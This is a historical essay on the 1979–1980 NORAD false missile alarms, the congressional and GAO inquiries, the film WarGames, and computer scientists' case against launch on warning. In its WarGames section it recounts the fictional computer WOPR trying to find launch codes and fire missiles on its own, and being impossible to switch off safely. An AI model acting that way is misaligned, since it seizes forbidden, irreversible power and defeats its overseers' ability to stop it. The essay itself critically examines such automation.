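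By June 1980 he was more categorical. In a memorandum quoted by Time, he acknowledged that the automated parts of the system might occasionally produce "ambiguous or misleading indications", but told Carter there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" because of them. Past successes could not establish that. One of his earlier assurances had also covered less than it seemed to. In November he had written that his new rule for the test computer had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence, but within four months test data had twice entered the network as real, and in June a chip failed.

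### What Hart and Goldwater counted

John Stennis, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked for an inquiry on 20 June 1980, two weeks after the last of the alarms. He assigned it to Gary Hart, a Democrat from Colorado, and Barry Goldwater, a Republican from Arizona. Hart visited the Pentagon's command centre and NORAD, while committee staff went to SAC. The senators issued secret and public versions of their report on 9 October.

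Hart and Goldwater counted how often the warning system had required people to confer, and how far each matter had gone.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | 0 | 0 | 0 |

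On average, duty officers held about seven routine conferences a day and considered a possible threat to North America every four days. They raised about one in 37 of these threats to the next level, and none to the president. So the people whose judgment Brown relied on had a lot of practice. Routine conferences became almost three times as frequent in 1980, and the senators did not explain why.

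Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because the human part had corrected the electronic part. They also wrote that the alarms of 3 and 6 June had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war. They did not extend that verdict to 9 November, which is a harder case because NORAD's own screens had shown a simulated attack designed to look real.

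All 3,703 conferences followed either a sensor's detection of a physical event or a change to the sensors themselves. The count excludes computer and communications faults that sent out false information. NORAD's spokesmen thought these happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of them before June 1980. The count is therefore good evidence that officers could dismiss ordinary false detections, but much weaker evidence of how they would handle a fault that filled a screen with missiles, which Stennis had asked the senators to investigate.

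Eighteen months is also a short time to look for a rare mistake. Suppose officers and leaders would believe a false alarm, with disastrous results, *r* times a year on average, at random. The chance of getting through eighteen months without such a mistake is e^(−1.5*r*), which is still 5 per cent when *r* is 2. A clean record of that length can rule out only a rate above about two disasters a year, and nobody thought the rate was anywhere near that high. Brown gave a better reason to think the risk was low: several people with separate sources of information would all have to be wrong.

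### What the senators conceded

The same inquiry found weaknesses in the human part of the warning system. On 3 June there "seemed to be an air of confusion" even after everyone had decided that the data were wrong. The senators asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that came while they were still looking for the fault behind a burst of bad data. Checklists would help people under great pressure, but perhaps nobody could write one for every situation. The senators were unsure that the training taught controllers when to rely on their own judgment instead. They left these questions open. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory was still studying weaknesses in the way NORAD's staff and computers worked together.

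Scepticism about the screens prevented trouble in June, but it is also a difficulty for the defence of human judgment, because a real attack could follow bad data. An officer who has correctly dismissed 200 missiles on a Tuesday and 2,000 on the Friday has good reason to doubt the next display. If that display is genuine, the doubt uses up minutes that the bomber crews need to escape.

Four Air Force commands shared responsibility for the warning system. SAC managed the sensors, a communications command ran the electronics, and a third command developed new equipment. The Aerospace Defense Command, the American part of NORAD, was left to run the command post and interpret the data. Air defence had shrunk over the previous decade, partly because Congress wanted smaller headquarters, and missile warning had suffered too, even though it was becoming more important. Hart and Goldwater wanted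 one commander to manage the equipment. They also wanted to keep the people who judged whether an attack was under way separate from those who would respond to it. In 1989 GAO was still urging the Pentagon to appoint a single manager.

The senators criticized procurement more harshly. The Pentagon bought computers for missile warning under the same rules as computers for payroll and leave records, and a typical improvement took five to seven years. In most cases the equipment was obsolete before anyone used it. The system NORAD was then using had been conceived in 1968 and came into service in 1979.

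This is consistent with the finding that people caught the errors in June. But the senators also wrote that false alerts would happen again and that the country must rely on "the collective judgment of the people manning the system". The senators thought the government had neglected the equipment, and they were asking those people to make up for it.

### The auditors and the House hearings

Representative Jack Brooks resented the complaint about the procurement rules. The rules came from a 1965 law known as the Brooks Act, and he chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, which oversaw it. In December 1980 he asked GAO to investigate, writing that the Senate report had alluded to the buying process as one of the primary causes of the failures. He exaggerated, because Hart and Goldwater had blamed the rules for old equipment, not for the false alarms.

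GAO found no evidence linking the law to the alarms or the delays. Buying the 427M computers had taken 34 months, which was normal, but getting them to work had taken far longer. The whole project was expected to take 155 months, when 64 was typical, and was $80 million to $100 million over budget. Eight contractors answered to four Air Force offices, only one of them at NORAD. The standard military computers lacked the capacity for the job, so NORAD had postponed 49 requirements for missile warning and was spending nearly $3 million a year to make their software respond in real time. *Missile System Review* (1981), GAO's testimony to the House, added that the Air Force had not acted effectively on earlier warnings and had accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the false attack appeared on NORAD's screens.

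Brown had called that alarm "a freak incident", but GAO judged that both it and the June alarms were preventable, and blamed faulty procedures and too few checks on outgoing messages. This makes it harder to say that the machine erred and people corrected it, because the duty officers' good judgment made up for poor human judgment earlier on. People had refused NORAD the money for a separate test computer. Someone had also designed a filler message that one bad digit could turn into an attack warning.

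GAO also claimed that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". Its only evidence was a list of the conferences, so the phrase is a poor basis for calling the alarms near misses.

Brooks's subcommittee held hearings on 19 and 20 May 1981. Milton Socolar, the acting head of GAO, told it that the situation at NORAD was "very close to critical", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Home-front shield needs replacing, Congress told* (1981). General Hartinger defended the system and pointed to improvements since the alarms.

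Richard DeLauer, the new head of research and engineering at the Defense Department, testified for the Pentagon on the second day. He had brought a circuit board like the one that failed. "It was a failure of a chip," he said (House Committee on Government Operations, *Hearing on the Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD)*, 1981). He conceded that human error had also contributed, and he accepted GAO's account of the computers as fact. He reported that a team of outside experts had unanimously judged the repairs adequate, and that the system had run without a flaw since it returned to normal operation in November 1980.

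Brooks complained that it took "135 signatures to buy a widget", and DeLauer agreed that there were too many. The Pentagon later corrected the figure, saying the request in question had passed through 168 hands.

DeLauer also quoted a June 1980 press release, which suggests that the officers' quick recovery depended on most of the machinery working correctly as well as on good judgment. Neither the sensors nor NORAD's main computer had registered an attack, and "consequently" staff recognised the false reports within two or three minutes.

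The committee remained concerned about the equipment and in 1982 published a report titled *NORAD Computer Systems Are Dangerously Obsolete*. That year the Pentagon told Congress it would replace the computers by 1987, according to GAO testimony from 1985.

### Moscow's protest and the fear of a chain reaction

On 14 November 1979, days after the false alarm, Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a secret complaint through his ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He called the incident "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wrote that "there should be no errors in such matters". According to the National Security Archive, he was especially concerned by press reports that American leaders had not known about the warning at the time.

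For the Pentagon this was part of the good news, since officers had recognised the alarm as false before anyone needed to call the president. From Moscow it looked as though American military aircraft had taken off in response to an imaginary attack without the president's knowledge. Hart put a similar question to NORAD's staff when he visited that December. They told him that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. That was a reasonable answer to a senator, who could go to Colorado and ask, but a foreign government would have had to take it on trust.

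Marshall Shulman, who advised Secretary of State Cyrus Vance on Soviet policy, thought the Soviet side had some reason to worry. In a memorandum of 16 November he wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". The senators' counts support his claim about frequency but do not show whether he was right about complacency, because someone who considers a possible missile threat every four days may become expert at it or stop taking it seriously.

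Shulman also lost the argument over how to answer Brezhnev. The Pentagon's draft called the Soviet message "inaccurate and unacceptable", language he thought "gratuitously insulting". Vance approved a harsh version by accident and did not want to reopen the matter. A fairly junior official delivered it on 4 December, with an assurance that American forces were under "reliable control". The word "inaccurate" may have referred to a Soviet claim that strategic forces had gone on alert, which Brown denied, but it did not fairly describe the complaint that the president had not been told. The Soviet embassy replied two weeks later that Moscow had acted out of "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted a polemic.

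American officials also wanted to reassure NATO governments, which were debating whether to accept new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. The State Department feared that Moscow would use the alarm to cast doubt on American control of nuclear weapons, so it briefed the allies on 28 November about the "redundant and complete" American safeguards. The defence of human judgment was therefore also a diplomatic message, and officials had a strong incentive to leave out the doubts that Brown expressed to Carter in private.

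After the June alarms, Dobrynin raised the subject with Edmund Muskie, Vance's successor. According to the National Security Archive, Muskie played the problem down, arguing that people would assess any false signal before it could lead to war. But human checks on the American side could prevent only an American launch. Reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed official said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do," and would not rule out the possibility.

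The best objection anyone made at the time was that precautions taken after a false warning, though reversible, may cause the other side to react before they end. The defence of human judgment does not really answer it. Brown himself told Carter that any warning, false or not, would lead SAC to raise the readiness of its bombers. The Harvard Crimson made this objection against Hart and Goldwater in 1981, citing the Pacific Command's aircraft, which took off after the all-clear on 3 June. The critics had no evidence of a Soviet reaction, however, and the Archive thinks it unclear whether Soviet intelligence had even noticed the November alert before the newspapers reported it.

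### What the duty officers had to go on

All four threat assessment conferences ended correctly, but the staff did not have the same kind of help each time.

| Date | What the warning system reported | What showed that there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | One missile heading for the sea off Oregon, from a single radar | No second radar confirmed it, and the time of impact passed |
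| 9 November 1979 | More than 200 submarine missiles, on NORAD's display | Working satellites and radars had detected nothing |
| 15 March 1980 | A real Soviet launch that might reach North America | The missiles landed in the Soviet Far East |
| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles, different at each command post | The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers made no sense |

The June displays were the easiest to doubt. The November display was plausible, but the sensors contradicted it, and a computer could also have compared the display with the sensor data. In June people had an advantage over machines because they noticed that the displayed attack was absurd, which nobody had programmed a machine to check. At SAC they acted on this only after the crews had gone to their bombers under standing instructions.

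It probably also helped that American and Soviet forces were not confronting each other in November 1979 or June 1980, so a surprise attack seemed unlikely before anyone looked at the sensors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says people were sceptical from the beginning in November because tension with the Soviet Union was low. This is only partly right, because relations were already poor, and the staff also dismissed the June alarm within minutes even though the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan by then.

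A rough calculation suggests how much this mattered. Suppose that working sensors are a thousand times more likely to show nothing when an alarm is false than when it is real. In a severe crisis, an officer might at first think an attack and a fault equally likely. If the sensors then showed nothing, the officer should put the chance of an attack at only about one in a thousand. Human judgment is therefore probably reliable in a crisis when the sensors show nothing. If one sensor does report a missile and nothing else can confirm or refute it, the officer's conclusion depends mostly on his earlier beliefs, which a crisis changes. Scott Sagan later raised a related possibility, that a real Soviet missile test might have coincided with one of the computer errors.

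The equipment might also have been less useful in a crisis. Hanson's *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'*, a Reuter dispatch of June 1981, described a draft GAO report on the military's worldwide computer network. The auditors found that the network failed "during times of crisis", when traffic was heaviest. Pentagon officials called the criticism exaggerated and said that only five of NORAD's 87 computers belonged to the network. Other officials replied that those five were linked to the warning satellites, that the backup system was antiquated, and that a failure could leave several crucial minutes in which a real attack might go undetected. If they were right, the sensor displays that exposed the false alarms in 1979 and 1980 could have been missing when officers most needed them, and a blank screen might have meant a computer failure rather than the absence of an attack.

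In October and March a sensor had reported something, and the doubt lasted until the missile was due to land or had landed. Nobody would have started a nuclear war over one missile heading for the Pacific. But if a similar report had shown a larger attack on the silos, a president relying on launch on warning would have had to decide whether to launch before the expected time of impact, while the report was still in doubt.

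## WarGames and its effect on policy, 1983–1986

*WarGames*, a thriller directed by John Badham, opened in American cinemas on 3 June 1983 and was one of the five highest-earning films there that year. People mostly remember its hacker, David Lightman, a Seattle teenager who dials into a military computer while looking for games and nearly starts a nuclear war. The near-disaster is possible only because the Pentagon has already taken the officers out of its missile launch centres.

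### The officers who would not turn their keys

In the opening scenes, the Air Force runs a surprise drill, and many missile officers refuse to turn the keys that would launch their missiles. John McKittrick, an engineer at NORAD, concludes that the launch centres must be automated. The military gives control of them to a computer called WOPR, which continuously simulates nuclear wars and learns from the results.

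McKittrick is responding to a real problem. Suppose a launch needs two officers, and each would refuse a valid order one time in ten, independently of the other. Crews would then fail to launch 19 per cent of the time. But if one officer in a thousand would launch without orders, the chance that both members of a crew would do so is one in a million. Requiring two people therefore makes retaliation less reliable but an unauthorised launch much less likely. McKittrick's computer removes the risk that officers will refuse a valid order, but also the protection that a second officer provides against an unauthorised launch.

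In the film, the commanders at NORAD still choose whether to retaliate, and WOPR replaces only the officers who would carry out the order, so nobody has decided to let a machine start a war. When David asks to play Global Thermonuclear War, WOPR runs the game and sends the simulated Soviet attack to NORAD's screens. The game continues after he disconnects because WOPR's program does not distinguish a simulation from a war.

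The danger first comes from launch on warning. NORAD's officers believe the attack on their screens is real and prepare to retaliate, until David and Stephen Falken, a scientist who worked on the computer, persuade them to wait for the first impacts. Three bases that should have been destroyed then report no damage. If the attack had been real, the United States would have lost those bases and perhaps many missiles by waiting. The film treats this as a risk worth taking, but the audience already knows that the attack is false, so the choice looks easier than it would be.

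WOPR then tries to launch the missiles itself by searching for the launch codes, which are all it needs because there are no officers in the launch centres. Disconnecting the computer would also cause a launch, so nobody can safely turn it off, as with the doomsday device in *Dr. Strangelove*. The film's best argument about machine launch authority is that a government may create it by accident. McKittrick only wanted launch crews to obey orders, but by removing the crews he also removed the last people who could refuse a mistaken order.

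The ending is less convincing. Falken and David make WOPR play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It then simulates its nuclear wars, finds no winner in any of them, and stops. By the same logic, it would have launched if it had found a winning strategy.

### Where the plot came from

Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes began a screenplay in 1979 about a dying scientist and a clever delinquent. The story did not involve computers until their research changed it. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, describes their visit to Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND who had warned in 1967 that networks would let skilled outsiders into secret files. They asked him whether a boy could reach NORAD's computer by telephone. Ware, who had helped design its software, told them that the computer was supposed to be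 closed, but that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends.

Ware's answer supports the break-in in the film, but the film's argument about people and machines has a different source. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls touring NORAD with Parkes and then having a drink with its commander, James Hartinger, who became the model for the film's general. Hartinger liked their message about keeping humans in the loop. He told them that the Defense Department was always pressing him to "get humans out of the loop so we can move faster", and that there had been some false alarms.

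Lasker was recalling a conversation from some forty years earlier. If his memory is accurate, Hartinger was probably talking about how quickly NORAD assessed a warning, since he did not control the missiles. The 1980 repairs, however, had increased human control by requiring NORAD's commander to release every outgoing warning.

The film's simulated attack on live screens closely resembles the alarm of November 1979, and Hartinger's remark shows that the writers had heard about false alarms from the man in charge. But neither Lasker nor Kaplan traces the plot to that alarm. Unlike the officers in 1979, those in the film cannot compare the display with the sensors, so they have to wait to see whether the bases explode.

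### Reagan's question

Ronald and Nancy Reagan had been dinner guests of Lasker's parents when he was a boy, and he arranged through Mrs Reagan for them to see the film at Camp David. They watched it on 4 June, the day after it opened. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was there, told MEL Magazine that the room was quiet afterwards until Mrs Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor, referring to the scene in which David uses the ring from a drink can to get a free call from a payphone, said that it could, because he had done it himself.

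The following Wednesday, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. According to Kaplan, whose account draws on interviews and documents in the Reagan Library, Reagan put down his notes and described the film's plot in detail while some of the lawmakers hid smiles. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey reported back that "the problem is much worse than you think."

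The question had at least two possible meanings. Reagan might have been asking whether an outsider could break into military computers, or whether a computer could bring the country to the edge of nuclear war by mistake. Kaplan takes him to have meant the first. Weinberg understood Mrs Reagan's very similar question the second way, as asking about a malfunction that nearly caused a nuclear disaster.

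Vessey's staff sent the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had been an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and reasoned that others could someday do the same to the United States. He answered the question about intruders, which his background had prepared him to do. If Vessey's staff had instead asked someone who worked on launch procedures, the reply might have been about false alarms and how much time a president would have to decide.

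### Directive 145

Kaplan writes that Reagan's question led to 15 months of memoranda and studies, and then to National Security Decision Directive 145, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. The directive, published by the White House as *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), is about keeping information secret. It describes telecommunications and computer systems as "highly susceptible to interception" and unauthorised access. It. set up a committee to write security policies for them and made the NSA's director the national manager for this work. The released version, which has one passage deleted, contains nothing about nuclear launch, missile warning or NORAD.

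The directive let the NSA examine only government computer systems. Private companies were to receive encouragement, advice and, where appropriate, help. Kaplan therefore overstates the agency's role when he writes that the directive put it in charge of securing all the country's computers, whether they belonged to the government, businesses or individuals. The directive's reach still alarmed Representative Jack Brooks, whose subcommittee had held the 1981 hearings on NORAD's computers. He sponsored a law to override it because he did not want an agency that spied on foreigners involved in Americans' daily lives.

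An early draft of the directive partly supports the story that the film led to it. The draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives with a CIA routing sheet dated 7 September 1983. A small group led by Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had first met on 29 August, less than three months after Reagan questioned Vessey. The group was rewriting Jimmy Carter's 1977 directive on telecommunications. The main change was to include computers, which the CIA official who wrote the routing sheet called controversial.

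The timing and the decision to add computers both fit Kaplan's account. But neither the draft nor the routing sheet mentions the film, and the government might have revised a six-year-old policy anyway. By late August, officials also had a real intrusion to worry about. That summer, a group of Milwaukee teenagers called the 414s had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, and reporters called it "the 'WarGames' case". The film probably brought the subject to the president's attention sooner and may have helped get computers into the directive, but it is hard to say more than that.

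The changes between the draft and the final version show that officials had argued about the NSA's power over other agencies. The draft gave the NSA's director a veto over the Commerce Department's computer security standards. The final version transferred that veto to a group of senior officials and required the NSA to tell the head of a department before monitoring its systems. The disputes did not concern who or what should launch missiles.

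### The hearings and the computer crime laws

One of the 414s, 17-year-old Neal Patrick, testified before a House science subcommittee on 26 September 1983. BRG's article *Nervous System* describes him as a fan of *WarGames*. According to the Associated Press (2015), a member asked Patrick when he had understood the ethical implications of what he was doing, and he answered, "When the FBI was at my door." Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees considering the anti-hacking bills watched clips from the film, and that it was described as a realistic picture of the threat.

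A realistic picture was useful because reliable numbers were scarce. In a White House memorandum before the subcommittee's second hearing, Roberts (1983) noted that the FBI planned to testify that it had no accurate statistics on computer crime. Federal auditors, testifying the same day as the FBI, said that the potential for losing data was growing and that the government needed a comprehensive policy (GAO, *Telecommunications Security and Privacy*, 1983).

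The House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials concluded in *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) that the greatest threat came from people with authorised access, despite the publicity about hackers. It listed banks, electric power, telephones and air traffic control among the vulnerable systems. It also asked for an "early warning" system to alert the public to problems with new technology such as electronic mail. Reagan signed Directive 145 five months later, and GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) found it broadly in line with the subcommittee's recommendations.

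Congress passed the first federal law against hacking in October 1984 as part of a larger crime bill. The law made it a crime to break into government computers and a felony to obtain classified information that way. Nobody knew how much computer crime there was. *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984*, an encyclopedia article, quotes a House report that nonetheless warned of hackers who could "trespass into both private and public computer systems". Two years later, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act added offences and penalties.

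Work on this legislation began before the film. Congress had been studying computer crime for about ten years, and the House Subcommittee on Civil and Constitutional Rights' *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act of 1981* (1982) records a hearing on a bill by Representative Bill Nelson in September 1982, nine months before the film opened. *WarGames* gave the bills' supporters an example that every member of Congress could follow, and the 414s gave them a real case, which may well have helped a stalled idea become law. But while the law would have let prosecutors charge David, it would have left WOPR in control of the missiles.

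Better computer security could make a false alarm less likely, which is the strongest reason to connect these measures with nuclear risk. It could keep out an intruder able to simulate an attack as plausible as the one on NORAD's screens in 1979. But it would not have prevented the false alarms caused by the moonrise or the faulty chip, and it would not give a president more time to decide.

### Launch authority after the film

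David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers and was one of the models for David, made the largest claim for the film's influence. He told MEL Magazine that after Reagan saw it, the Americans and the Russians took their systems further offline and "more humans were put in the loop", but he gave no example. Hart and Goldwater had already officially stated in 1980 that only trained people could direct the response to a warning, and machines had no launch authority for Reagan to withdraw.

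No change in who could launch American missiles, or on what evidence, can be traced to *WarGames*. Reagan could have withdrawn the option of launching on warning, which the film also attacks, but by Bruce Blair's account that option expanded during the 1980s. Reagan's directive on launch on warning was already two years old when he saw the film. Weinberg thought the film had strengthened Reagan's wish to be rid of nuclear weapons, but denied that films had changed Reagan's policies, because his views on the nuclear danger were older than any film he saw at Camp David.

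Reviewers of *WarGames* noticed its nuclear argument at once. Roger Ebert, quoted in *Computer Chronicles Revisited, Part 7*, took its message to be that an overconfident "thinking machine" would sooner or later blow everyone up. A *Tucson Citizen* reviewer, whose piece is reprinted in Click Americana's *WarGames movie*, considered the film alongside the MX missile and deterrence.

Campbell (1985), in *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts*, used the film to open an argument about launch on warning. In his summary, an officer has five minutes to decide whether the attack on his screen is real, and at the last second trusts his own judgement over the computer's. Campbell left out the missile officers and WOPR's attempt to launch, which makes the story a simple victory for human judgement. He then argued that such victories would become harder as weapons got faster. By his estimate,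 an attack by submarine missiles left two minutes to choose a response, and weapons in space might one day leave none. (He was careless with some of his times, and gave land-based missiles a flight of two hours instead of about 30 minutes.)

Campbell also made McKittrick's case better than the film does. About 115,000 Americans had duties closely connected with nuclear weapons, and each year from 1975 to 1977 the military removed about 5,000 of them as unreliable, most often for drug abuse. Computers do not drink, get bored or suffer from stress. But he objected that nobody can program a computer for every combination of events in a crisis. If each of 60 incidents could either happen or not, there would be more than a billion billion combinations.

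Most of those combinations would not change the right decision, and a duty officer could not rehearse them all either. An officer can still notice an absurdity that nobody planned for, as the staff did in June 1980, but that takes time, and according to Campbell's figures the officer had less and less of it.

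## Computer scientists against launch on warning, 1981–1990

In 1981, researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, California, started an electronic mailing list about computers and nuclear war. It grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which incorporated in 1983. Many of its members worked on large computer systems and knew how often such systems behave in ways their builders don't expect. They doubted that anyone could be sure a warning system would work in a real crisis, so they opposed any policy that depended on one working.

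The NORAD failures were their best evidence. Most facts about nuclear command systems were secret, but Hart and Goldwater had published enough about the 1980 alarms for a programmer to judge the design. Any chip can fail, but sending attack warnings without a standard error check was a basic mistake, and it suggested that other parts of the system might be worse than the public assumed.

Doctors who campaigned against nuclear weapons gave the group an early audience. Eight people from CPSR's chapter in Madison, Wisconsin, wrote a paper for a medical symposium in October 1983, which Neumann (1985) lists in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, an e-mail digest he moderated. The group's two fullest arguments, Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) and Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), both grew out of papers for congresses of International Physicians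 for the Prevention of Nuclear War.

Alan Borning, of the University of Washington, thought that the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, because the procedures left people enough time to notice that a computer was wrong. He therefore accepted much of the official defence of human judgment, and asked what would happen if a government took that time away.

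### How large systems fail

Borning traced computer failures to broken hardware, hardware or software design errors, incomplete specifications, and human error. Serious failures often combined several of these causes. He drew most of his examples from outside the military.

| Case | What went wrong | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ARPANET, a computer network, 1980 | A hardware fault made one high-priority process use up the network's resources | The whole network collapsed, though its designers had meant it to survive any single fault |
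| First space shuttle launch | A repair to the software left a 1-in-67 chance that the computers would start out of step | Controllers postponed the launch at the last minute |
| Gemini V spacecraft | A programmer had left out the earth's motion around the sun | The capsule landed 100 miles from its target |
| Five nuclear reactors, 1979 | An earthquake program let positive and negative numbers cancel out when it should have added their sizes | The operators had to shut the reactors down |
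| Browns Ferry nuclear plant, 1975 | A fire started in one cable tray | The fire disabled many backup safety systems together |

Spare components are the usual protection against broken hardware, but they can share a cause of failure, as SAC's duplicate lines did in November 1961. Suppose that each of four computers fails once in a thousand flights. If they fail independently, all four will fail together about once in a trillion flights. But if the cause is a mistake in software that all four run, they will fail together once in a thousand flights, as often as a single computer would. The shuttle's four main computers ran the same software. It also carried a fifth with different software, but the fault lay in synchronising the machines, which a single computer would not have needed.

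Repairs carry a similar risk. Borning cited an estimate that a software fix has a 20 to 50 per cent chance of introducing a new error. Removing 100 errors would therefore take about 125 fixes at the low end of that range and 200 at the high end, because the new errors need fixing too. Repairs eventually eliminate the errors only if people find them all and the system's requirements stay the same, but a military system has to change whenever the weapons do.

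People can fail in simple ways. Borning retold a story from the writer Daniel Ford, who had asked General Paul Wagoner, then in charge of NORAD's combat operations, to demonstrate the special telephone to the Pentagon. Wagoner picked it up and nothing happened, and he explained, "I didn't know that I had to dial '0' to get the operator."

A list of failures does not show how often a given system will fail, and someone could make an equally long list of computers that worked. Borning claimed only that there was "considerable doubt" whether anyone could make the warning system reliable enough, not that it would fail. He argued that a computer able to help start a nuclear war must meet a higher standard than any other. His argument puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to depend on the machine, which seems right when a mistake could kill hundreds of millions of people, although a supporter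 of launch on warning could answer that failing to deter an attack would kill as many.

He also agreed that warning systems could improve. NORAD's largest computers in the mid-1980s had been designed twenty years earlier, mainly for processing data in batches, and the Air Force planned to replace them in 1988. Modern equipment and better programming methods would certainly remove some errors, but he doubted they could help when the designers had told the computer to do the wrong thing.

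### A correct program and the moon

Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist at the Xerox laboratory, devoted his whole paper to that problem. The Defense Department had been spending millions of dollars on program verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a program is correct. Smith argued that such a proof would not have prevented the moonrise alarm of 1960 and could not make an automatic launch-on-warning system safe.

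A program's specification describes the result the designers want, and the program lists the steps for producing it. A proof of this kind shows that any computer following those steps will produce a result that fits the specification.

Smith gave the example of a program that splits a number C into two factors, A and B. The specification might be that A × B = C. Someone writes a program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is correct, since 1 × 14 is 14, but the specification did not rule out this useless answer. If the designer adds that neither number may be 1, the program can return −1 and −14, which also meets the new specification. Anyone can see the mistake in these answers, but the designers of a missile warning system may not get the chance to notice a similar one.

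Both the specification and the program also rest on a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world the computer has to deal with. Every model leaves things out, because a model that included everything would be too complicated to use. The proof concerns only what follows within the model. It does not show whether the model fits the world, and Smith wrote that computer science had no theory for answering that question.

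Suppose that, before the moonrise, the designers at Thule had specified that the computer must report an attack whenever a strong echo appeared to come from an object at missile range. A programmer could have implemented that specification perfectly, and a mathematician could have proved that the program met it. The program would still have followed its specification by reporting an attack when the moon's late echo made the moon appear to be at that range. Checking the proof would not have revealed the problem, because the model behind the specification did not include the moon.

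For this reason, Smith thought calling these results "proofs of correctness" was somewhere between misleading and immoral. He preferred the term "relative consistency", since the results show only that two descriptions agree. He still thought them useful, because writing a precise specification often reveals mistakes.

His reasoning applies to every computer that acts on the world, including those that help to land aircraft, so it cannot show on its own that launch on warning is unusually dangerous. Launch on warning differs from most uses of computers because a mistaken launch cannot be corrected. People trust most programs because they have used them for a long time, and Smith wrote that during this period "there always has to be room for failure". There was room at Thule, where NORAD's staff dismissed the alarm and engineers changed the equipment so that the moon no longer caused false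 alarms. If the same signal had launched missiles, anything learned from the error would have come too late to correct it.

### Systems that nobody can test in a crisis

Without a proof, engineers can still test a system, but designers write tests for the events they have thought of. Borning argued that the worst failures come from events the designers did not anticipate. Smith made the same objection to simulations. A simulation of the sky is based on its designers' model, and if they have forgotten the moon, they will probably leave it out of the simulation too.

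Routine operation reveals some of these omissions. The warning system had run every day for decades, but almost entirely in peacetime. It had never operated with American and Soviet forces both on high alert, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference for a suspected attack. Getting that experience would require more crises. A system that failed dangerously in one crisis out of a hundred would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 crises without a failure, so engineers would need roughly 300 successes, with no failures, to be fairly confident that the true rate was lower.

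Borning expected the warning systems to perform worse in a crisis, partly because officers who expected an attack would be slower to blame a warning on the computer. The two countries' forces would also react to each other, and he suggested thinking of the American and Soviet systems as one large system, in which an American alert could prompt a Soviet one and so on. In calm periods, enough people were checking to catch a single error, or perhaps a few. On high alert, each side would respond faster and leave less time to check.

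Pentagon officials said they saw no discernible rise in Soviet readiness after the false alarm of 3 June 1980. That was evidence against the worst fears of escalating alerts, though it came from a quiet month. When reporters asked about the danger of such escalation, Assistant Secretary of Defense Thomas Ross replied, "I'm going to duck that question."

Borning's best example of a misleading crisis involved hardly any computers. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received reports that unidentified jets were flying over Turkey, 100 Soviet MiG fighters were over Syria, a British bomber had been shot down there, and a Soviet fleet was passing through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that these events might trigger NATO's war plan, which then called for a massive nuclear attack on the Soviet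 Union. The jets turned out to be a flock of swans, and the MiGs were escorting the Syrian president. The bomber had suffered a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

Each report had an innocent explanation, but together they looked like preparations for war. Four independent coincidences would have seemed very unlikely, so someone assessing the reports might have concluded that they shared a cause. People made that mistake without computers, but Borning worried that computers would make it harder to catch, because the military was starting to use them for "data fusion", in which a program combines reports from many sources into a single picture. An officer who sees only the combined picture cannot easily tell that one of the reports behind it was caused by swans.

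### Borning's case against launch on warning

Borning concluded that it would be irresponsible for either country to adopt a policy that required its warning computers never to fail. Launch on warning was such a policy because it would take away the time people had used to catch the earlier errors.

He expected that a government adopting launch on warning would switch it on only during a crisis, and he thought this restriction undermined the case for it. A government that fully trusted its warning system would have no reason to switch the policy off in peacetime, so the restriction implied that the government would be relying on a system it doubted when it most needed to be careful. An attack is also most likely in a crisis, so the policy's benefit rises along with its risk, but this helps the case for it only if warnings stay about as reliable as they are in peacetime, which nobody could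 test.

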